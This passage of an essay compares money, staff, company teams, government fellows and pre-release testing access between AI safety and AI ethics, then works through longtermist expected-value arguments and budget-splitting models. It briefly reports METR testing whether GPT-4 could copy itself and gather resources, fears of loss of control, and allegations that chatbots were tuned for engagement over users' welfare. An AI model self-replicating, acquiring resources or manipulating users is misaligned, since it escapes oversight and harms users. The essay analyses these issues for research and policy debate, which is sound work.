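Their figures on co-authorship distance are also mixed. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, below the 21.5% expected if labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are, so by this measure an ethics researcher is no closer to other ethics researchers than to people in safety. Safety looks like a fairly tight field and ethics a looser one. That may help explain why AI safety has been better at acting together, though co-authorship patterns are at most a small part of the explanation.

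### Counting the people

The same data give the closest thing to a direct headcount comparison. Of the 20,690 authors, 9,634 wrote only on safety, 7,264 only on ethics and 3,792 on both. That is about 1.3 safety authors for each ethics author, and the two fields produced almost the same number of papers (2,874 and 2,959). But safety received at least five times as much philanthropic funding as ethics in most of the comparisons for 2025 and 2026.

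The count probably overstates the share of researchers who work on ethics. Two of the twelve conferences are the main ethics ones, while a good deal of safety research appears only in preprints, company reports and forum posts, which Roytburg and Miller left out. They also counted someone with a single paper the same as someone who works only in that field. Still, only very large corrections would raise the figure from 1.3 to five. Critics who infer from grants that hardly anyone works on present harms are mistaken, because universities employ many of the researchers who do, regardless of what foundations fund.

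Estimates of full-time staff exist mainly for safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400. The figures are what the author calls intuitive guesses, made after looking at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications. The list includes one organisation twice, and some of the growth since 2022 comes from counting more organisations.

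Most readers thought the figure was too low. One noted that the author had repeatedly revised past years' figures upwards, and suggested that the current one might be short by 50% to 100%. Another, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the analysis, thought it had missed dozens of organisations that do at least some work on AI safety. A range of 1,100 to 2,200 people seems a reasonable guess for 2025, and the grants promised in 2026 will have raised the number.

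Nobody appears to have made a comparable estimate for AI ethics. The best substitute is a study of demand for skills, *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, in which Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues examined 4.5 million American advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. They found 388,107 that asked for skills in AI ethics and 367,439 that asked for skills in AI governance, with 114,913 asking for both. On average, more than 100,000 advertisements a year asked for at least one of the two.

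These numbers are far larger than the 1,100 for safety, but the two can't sensibly be compared. An advertisement counted if it asked for things like "fairness" or "privacy law", so a bank looking for a data scientist who understands privacy rules could be included, even though it isn't hiring an AI ethicist. Wiese and colleagues point out that most of the jobs would not have ethics or governance in their titles. Their figures show that some work on present harms is done in ordinary jobs, often in finance, where regulators require it. Safety has few jobs of that kind, so its staff are easier to count.

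### The teams that companies closed

The leading laboratories employ few people on either kind of harm. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employ on safety. They declined to tell her, so she commissioned an estimate from Glass.ai, a firm that searches public profiles and websites. She reported the estimate of 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

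Glass.ai's count of 373 people covers both present and catastrophic harms, because it includes those who align models with human values, keep them secure, or try to stop them from driving users into psychosis. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but did not offer a better one. Anthropic objected that safety is part of every key team's work and not a separate function, which is plausible but impossible for an outsider to check.

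Companies have closed teams working on present harms and teams working on catastrophic ones. Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in December 2020 after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. She says Google fired her, and Google said she had resigned. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the rest of its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company rules. That November The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI products.

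In 2024, OpenAI dissolved Sutskever and Leike's team, within a year of promising it a fifth of the company's computing power. In October it also disbanded a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for more advanced AI. Miles Brundage, who led that team, now works on outside audits.

Companies cut ethics teams first, but they also cut safety teams, for reasons that sound similar. Stanford HAI describes Sanna Ali's interviews with 25 technology company employees, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI initiatives. The employees found it hard to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships their work depended on. Leike made nearly the same complaint about OpenAI, that safety had taken second place to products. This is better evidence for the claim of shared causes than most of what the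 "address both" side has offered, because the same pressure weakened both kinds of team in similar companies.

The rejoinder instead predicts that companies would sacrifice ethics staff and protect safety staff, and some critics think this has happened. All Tech Is Human's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* says that the remaining ethics posts are increasingly temporary contracts with no power over what a company builds, but gives no count. Glass.ai's count of 373 also includes safety fellows on temporary contracts, so insecure work is not limited to ethics.

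The 2026 departures don't fit neatly into either camp. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI warning that it optimised its models for engagement over users' welfare, as Adam Raine's parents also allege. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most.

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major models. He resigned in the autumn, the same week OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls Robinson's worries "mundane" and says Robinson is not that worried about existential risk. But in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Robinson compares misbehaving AI to a nuclear meltdown and expects a major loss of control to do far more harm than a meltdown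 would. He wants layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, which would help whichever account of his fears is right.

### Fellows in government

Critics have a stronger case when they complain about access to lawmakers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recruits people who know about emerging technology and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon's AI fellows, whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded, were working in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees with the most influence over AI rules.

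A fellow in such a post can help decide which experts a committee hears and which harms a draft bill defines. Groups that work on wrongful benefit decisions or biased hiring have no programme of similar size devoted to their subject, though their members can apply for general ones, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science's, which has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Horizon's defenders can say that Congress badly lacks technical staff, that the offices choose whom to take, and that fellows do not all share their funder's views. Even if all of this is true, a funder that pays for advisers influences what advice is available to Congress.

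How much the fellows changed is unclear. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and the reports that Biden's order required ended when the order did. Safety funders paid for access that ethics groups mostly could not afford, but in Washington that access has so far produced fewer results than either side expected.

### Who sees a model before release

Developers decide which outsiders may test a model before its release. At first they made some effort to include researchers on both present and catastrophic harms. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to more than 50 outside experts, and the safety report published with the model listed fairness, biological risk and cybersecurity among their specialities. The group that later became METR tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources.

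The arrangements that have lasted are narrower. The two government bodies that test unreleased models, one in Britain and one in the United States, have both turned away from bias. METR specialises in what agents can do on their own. Alarm about losing control of AI prompted Amodei's proposal to give evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI has since taken in evaluators whom Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls only "somewhat embedded". Such evaluators could study how a model treats a depressed teenager or a job applicant who writes in dialect, but no one has been assigned to do so.

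Bias auditors and academics have much less access. An auditor working under New York's hiring law depends on what the employer and the vendor provide. University researchers usually query a finished product as any customer would, without seeing the training data or usage records. Olson notes that growing secrecy has made their work harder.

Giving bias researchers the same early access that METR gets would only partly help. A tester can find out before release whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but much present harm depends on who uses a product and for how long. One ethics paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote says common evaluations cannot measure "impact on human perception and behavior". Researchers studying the harm alleged in the GPT-4o lawsuits would need records of real conversations over months, with protection for users' privacy.

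The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent for that kind of access, though it does not cover companies that only develop models. It lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including risks to fundamental rights and mental health.

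## Longtermist arithmetic and divided budgets

Donors, companies and governments could choose to correct the imbalances in money, staff and access. Some critics think longtermists never will, because longtermist calculations make any present harm look negligible. These critics conclude that a longtermist cannot sincerely promise to address both present and catastrophic AI harms. Longtermists have published their calculations, so anyone can work out what budget the calculations imply.

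### A hundred million lives

The best-known calculation is in Nick Bostrom's 2013 article "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) lives. He considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and conscious software.

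Now suppose that someone can lower the risk of losing that future by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸). The action would in all likelihood save nobody, but its expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up) is 100 million lives, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), turned this kind of multiplication into a general thesis that what matters most about our present actions is how they affect the far future, which begins in about a century. More exactly, it claims that in the most important decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. These decisions are how a society or donor spends unrestricted money and which career a person chooses.

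Their near-term benchmark is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Together these imply that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by 1 in a trillion. The table shows what $100 achieves under three estimates of how many people will ever live. The lowest assumes that humanity stays on Earth and never creates conscious software.

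| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion lives | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-future lives only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, bednets save more lives per dollar than asteroid detection and slightly more than pandemic prevention, but AI work still saves 4,000 times as many as bednets. That result depends on two guesses, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and that $1 billion would remove 1% of it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports either. They also work out what a determined sceptic would need to believe. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives on the lowest estimate,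 fewer than bednets do. They find this combination unreasonable but accept that others will disagree.

None of this estimates the value of work against biased hiring software or wrongful accusations of fraud. Bednets stand for the most good anyone can do in the near future, so a donor who follows the argument would fund work on AI's present harms only if it beat both bednets and AI safety.

### What the weights do to a budget

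Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide between catastrophic risk and present AI harms, and gives catastrophic risk 1,000 times the weight. The best split depends on how fast returns fall as spending rises.

With constant returns, every dollar spent in a field does as much good as the one before. If a dollar does more good against catastrophe than against present harms, the foundation should therefore spend everything on catastrophe, whether the ratio is 1,000 to 1 or 1.01 to 1.

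Constant returns are implausible for large sums, because the best projects usually get money first. A common alternative is logarithmic returns, where each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. If x is spending on catastrophic risk, y is spending on present harms, and a and b are their weights, the total good is a ln x + b ln y. The next dollar adds a/x in the first field and b/y in the second. The foundation does the most good when these are equal, which happens when x/y = a/b, so it should split the budget in proportion to the weights. At 1,000 to 1, it would still fund both, but present harms would get 1/1,001 of the budget, just under 0.1%, or about $99,900 of the $100 million.

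These weights differ from the per-dollar ratios in the table. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is a field's weight divided by what the field already receives, so neglected fields look better per dollar than their weights suggest. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, consider a case where the world spends 0.001% of its income on existential risk, about $1 billion a year. If the next dollar there does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the best share for existential risk is about 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best share is about 71%. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists think the ratio is 10 to 1 or less and others think it is 10,000 to 1 or more, so people who share the theory can disagree enormously about how much the world should spend on existential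 risk.

The model can also favour present harms. If safety donors give about 18 times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI's founders have pledged for an average year, someone who weights the two kinds of harm equally should think the next dollar does about 18 times as much good on present harms as on catastrophic ones. The ratio is rough, but it clearly favours present harms.

A gift of $1,000 barely changes the returns in either field, so a small donor who wants to do the most good should give all of it to whichever field currently has the higher return. A society can sensibly fund both fields while each of its small donors funds only one. Giving to only one field is therefore poor evidence that a donor thinks the other harm unimportant.

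### The charge of insincerity

The philosopher Émile Torres attacked Bostrom's reasoning in a short book, "Were the Great Tragedies of History 'Mere Ripples'?" The title quotes Bostrom, who wrote that even the worst wars and epidemics were mere ripples from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Torres imagines an altruist who follows Bostrom and must choose between two buttons. One saves a billion living people from electrocution, and the other lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by an almost imperceptible amount. Torres argues that, on Bostrom's figures, the altruist should press the second button without hesitating.

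Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, concedes that many of these criticisms of Bostrom are right, but argues that newer versions of longtermism, including Greaves and MacAskill's, escape them. In the case of the two buttons, the newer versions mostly don't. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, so any reduction in risk larger than one in a quadrillion (10⁹ / 10²⁴) outweighs the billion people. Greaves and MacAskill add limits that Torres's altruist lacks. They compare options that do no net harm in the near future, leave room for moral prohibitions such as one on torture, and list tiny probabilities among the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

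Some critics overstate the conclusion. An essay from global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, applies the argument to AI and concludes that "the arithmetic reduces every near-term intervention to insignificance". Greaves and MacAskill say that near-future benefits are not small in any absolute sense, only smaller than those available in the far future. Masrani, in *against longtermism*, a blog post on an earlier draft of their paper, took the view to be that one should "simply ignore the consequences" of actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years. The 2021 version of the paper still lets a donor look first at the far future alone when picking the best options. A longtermist can therefore sincerely believe that a wrongful accusation is a serious wrong and give nothing towards preventing the next one, which would make a promise to address that harm empty.

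Gebru and Torres make a broader accusation in the paper that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence to these movements, and the movements themselves to twentieth-century eugenics. In their account, people who want to build such systems use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to evade accountability for harm to marginalised groups. The accusation covers people who build AI as well as those who worry about it, because the prospect of a vast and happy future can be used to justify present harm. But an idea's ancestry doesn't show that the idea is wrong, or that everyone who worries about catastrophe holds it. Brauner and Chan, for example, based the fullest version of the "address both" reply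 on common causes and on a danger that might be only decades away.

No survey seems to have established how many safety researchers are longtermists. In the surveys that longtermists cite, researchers estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The median estimate was 5% in a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill use. Someone could accept that figure and still care only about people alive today. The charge of insincerity therefore applies to an unknown share of the people who give the "address both" reply. It may apply with more force to some of their funders, who have published their reasons.

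### Thorstad on the size of the future

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the figures in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, arguing that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing such risks. He begins with their use of cumulative risk. For 10¹⁶ people to live, humanity must survive ten million centuries. Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point applies to the total risk over that whole period, but someone acting now can mostly lower the risk only in this century, and every later century brings its own risk.

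In a simple model, humanity faces a risk of extinction r in each century, and there are N lives in each century it survives. If humanity gets through this century, the expected number of lives is N + N(1 − r) + N(1 − r)² + … = N/r. With Bostrom's billion people and a risk of 10% per century, that is 10¹⁰ lives. Lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 lives instead of 100 million. At a risk of 1% per century, it is worth 1,000 lives.

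In other work, Thorstad uses a similar model, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, to draw an awkward conclusion for people who think the danger is great. In this model, removing all of this century's risk is worth N, one century's worth of lives, however high the risk was. A higher risk leaves more to remove now, but it also shortens the expected future being saved.

Longtermists usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall close to zero once humanity has learned to handle dangerous technology. If the risk fell to 0.001% per century after this one, the expected future would be about 10¹⁴ lives, and Bostrom's tiny reduction would be worth about a million lives. Nobody knows whether the risk will fall like that. A longtermist can reply that even a 1% chance of it would leave an expected future of about 10¹² lives, a hundred times larger than the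 constant 10% risk allows. Thorstad's criticism greatly reduces the headline numbers, but this reply shows how hard it is to bring them down to an ordinary size. However, the smaller the chance that risk will fall, the more the argument depends on how people should treat small chances.

### Small probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, 1,000 times as many as the safe option. But someone who takes it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die. Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it always prefers such a gamble when the prize is big enough, however small the chance.

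Most people intuitively think that saving the 1,000 must at least be permissible, but it is difficult to build a theory that allows it. Greaves and MacAskill report an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that starts with a sure benefit and moves through a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning and a much larger prize than the one before. Anyone who prefers the first option to the last must at some step refuse a tiny drop in probability, no matter how much larger the prize becomes. That looks arbitrary too, so Greaves and MacAskill tentatively keep expected value.

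They also point out that the probabilities may not be tiny for a whole society. On their figures, spending $1 billion gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and people wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. On the same figures, a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance, and they think the worry about fanaticism has more force in that case.

This objection affects the size of the weights in a budget more than their order. A government that refused to act on one-in-a-trillion chances would still have reason to fund AI safety if it accepted the estimates of 0.1% and 1%. But it could also refuse to count lives that depend on a minuscule chance of settling the galaxy, which make up most of the trillion lives in the table.

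### Fixing the shares in advance

Another reply is that the calculation may be right but should not decide everything. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, set out a policy of worldview diversification in 2016. He used "worldview" to mean a set of moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as the belief that the far future matters most or that helping people now on good evidence matters most. He proposed putting significant resources behind each worldview he found highly plausible. His reasons included uncertainty about which worldview is right and the falling returns from spending everything on one cause.

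If the foundation with $100 million sets aside half for each kind of AI harm before doing any sums, present harms get $50 million instead of $99,900, about 500 times as much. By the foundation's own weights, in the logarithmic model, moving from the best division to an even one loses about 692 units of value on catastrophic harms and gains about 6 on present ones. To justify an even split, the foundation has to doubt the weights themselves.

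Averaging the weights to account for this doubt doesn't help much. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 50% chance that 1,000 to 1 is right and an equal chance that the two kinds of harm matter equally. The average weights are 500.5 to 1, and present harms get 0.2%. A theory on which the stakes are enormous dominates the average even when the foundation thinks it is as likely to be wrong as right. Diversification avoids this only because it sets each worldview's share by how plausible the worldview is and ignores how much would be at stake if it were true.

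The near-term share need not go to AI ethics, either. If half the $100 million is assigned to a worldview that prioritizes helping living people as cheaply as possible, spending that $50 million on bednets would save about 12,500 lives. Tuna and Moskovitz fund both AI safety and global health, which roughly fits this pattern. A funder who wants to give half an AI budget to AI's present harms needs another reason, for instance that people who profit from a technology owe something to those it injures. A donor could accept that claim about justice without any view on which charity saves the most lives.

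### Counting only people now alive

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that the case for preventing catastrophe doesn't depend on longtermism, as critics of longtermism sometimes suppose it does. Carl Shulman, who also worked on the race model described earlier, has advised Open Philanthropy, so he has an interest in the subject. He and Thornley think the longtermist argument "overshoots", because a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would have reason to cut pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would reject that.

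Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They project that a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would be at least 5/9, so the measures would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value this benefit at $646 billion, using the US transport department's lowest value for a life, $7 million, and a steep discount because the benefits come later. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and that part alone exceeds the cost.

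Worldwide, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people would save an expected 8 million lives. If the catastrophe would kill 5 billion, the figure is 5 million. Neither figure counts future generations.

The weak part of the argument is the estimate that the measures would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Under their most cautious assumptions about everything else, the measures would not pay for themselves if the true figure were below about 0.06 points.

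This would persuade a government more readily than a charity. At $400 billion for 8 million lives, the package costs $50,000 per life, which is much less than the United States spends to save a life through road safety but more than ten times what it costs to save one with bednets. For AI alone, Greaves and MacAskill's estimates imply that $1 billion saves 80,000 people in expectation, counting only those alive today, or one for every $12,500. If the risk is 5% instead of 0.1%, the cost falls to $250. Someone who gives no weight to the far future could therefore rank AI safety well below bednets or far above them, depending on a probability that nobody can measure.

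Shulman and Thornley's argument answers the charge of insincerity, because someone can take catastrophe very seriously while counting only people who are alive. Under their approach, a government follows cost-benefit analysis and funds every measure that is worth more than it costs, so measures against catastrophe and against wrongful benefit decisions could both pass. The Dutch state's compensation bill of at least €570 million suggests that preventing the benefits scandal would have been worth a good deal.

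But the argument on its own is a case for spending more on catastrophe, and present harms would need their own analysis. That can be hard, because discrimination and false accusation have no obvious price. Shulman and Thornley's proposal to count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments would help. They use it to justify refuges in which survivors could rebuild civilisation. If each American would pay $5 a year, the budget for such things would be $1.65 billion. Their precedents, however, are rules on wheelchair access and on preventing rape in prisons, for which the US Justice Department estimated what the public would pay to protect other people. These are much closer to the concerns of AI ethics than to extinction, and a regulator could use the same method to value a rule against biased software.

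### One remedy for both harms

If a single measure reduces both kinds of harm, a donor seems not to have to choose between them. Greaves and MacAskill give a reason to doubt this in a footnote about bednets. They think it unlikely that the best way to help people now is also the best way to improve the far future, and borrow the phrase "surprising and suspicious convergence" for such a coincidence. The same doubt applies to an audit that supposedly suits both a hiring tool and a frontier model.

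However, a shared remedy does not have to be the best against both harms. Suppose that a general duty to disclose how models work does 80% as much against present harms as the best specialised measure, and 30% as much against catastrophe. Someone who weights the harms equally should prefer it, since it scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and a specialised measure scores 1. Someone who weights catastrophe at 1,000 gets 300.8 from the shared remedy and 1,000 from the specialised one. That person should prefer the shared remedy only if it is more than 99.92% as effective against catastrophe as the specialised measure. Shared remedies therefore appeal mainly to people with moderate weights.

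Diminishing returns may bring the two groups closer together. Greaves and Tarsney describe a scenario in which a modest budget is enough to fund the best specialised work, such as research on controlling AI. After that, the most effective protections against catastrophe also help people now, including rational government, a working economy and a free and well-educated population. They find this somewhat more plausible than a world that gives up health care and the arts to fund laboratories working on catastrophic risk. If they are right, a longtermist should fund the specialised work first, and only then care about institutions that can admit and correct their mistakes, which the Dutch tax authority could not do.

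Some shared remedies can also be justified without weighing present harms against catastrophic ones. Shulman and Thornley observe that their pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they prevented only outbreaks about as bad as Covid-19, so governments can adopt them without forecasting extinction. An AI measure such as incident reporting could pass the same test if it prevented enough ordinary injuries to cover its cost, and any protection it gave against catastrophe would then cost nothing extra.

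### Safety researchers who reject "both"

Some people on the safety side reject the reply. Around 2023, some who feared extinction adopted the half-joking label "AI notkilleveryoneism", popularised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, because they thought "AI safety" had come to cover too much. Nate Soares made a related complaint, that the public would read the employees' letter of July 2026 as a warning about hacking. In their 2025 book, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", Yudkowsky and Soares argue for an international halt to superintelligence development. Someone who accepts that argument may expect a bill that combines an AI treaty with rules on hiring software to deliver the rules without the treaty.

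This position assumes a different kind of return, because if only a complete halt would prevent disaster, most of the work toward one has no value unless it succeeds. Suppose a campaign for a halt needs $80 million. A foundation that divides $100 million evenly between the campaign and present harms will spend $50 million on a campaign that fails, and the $50 million it spends on present harms will matter little if everyone dies. Under these assumptions, splitting the budget is worse than spending it all on either one.

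Nobody knows where the threshold is, which weakens the argument. Greaves and Tarsney cite Owen Cotton-Barratt's case that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, expected returns to spending on it are roughly logarithmic over a wide range, because each additional dollar has some chance of being the one that solves it. If so, a smaller campaign is worth less than a large one but still worth something. The survey by Trippenbach and colleagues also suggests that a campaign about extinction alone would persuade fewer people than one that also covers jobs and children.

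The objection is strongest for someone who is nearly certain of disaster. A person who puts the risk at 95% can reasonably say that almost nothing else matters until the risk falls, including most of what safety researchers work on. At the surveys' median estimate of 5%, there is a 95% chance that people will go on living with hiring software, benefits systems and chatbots, so neglecting the harm these do would very likely be a mistake.
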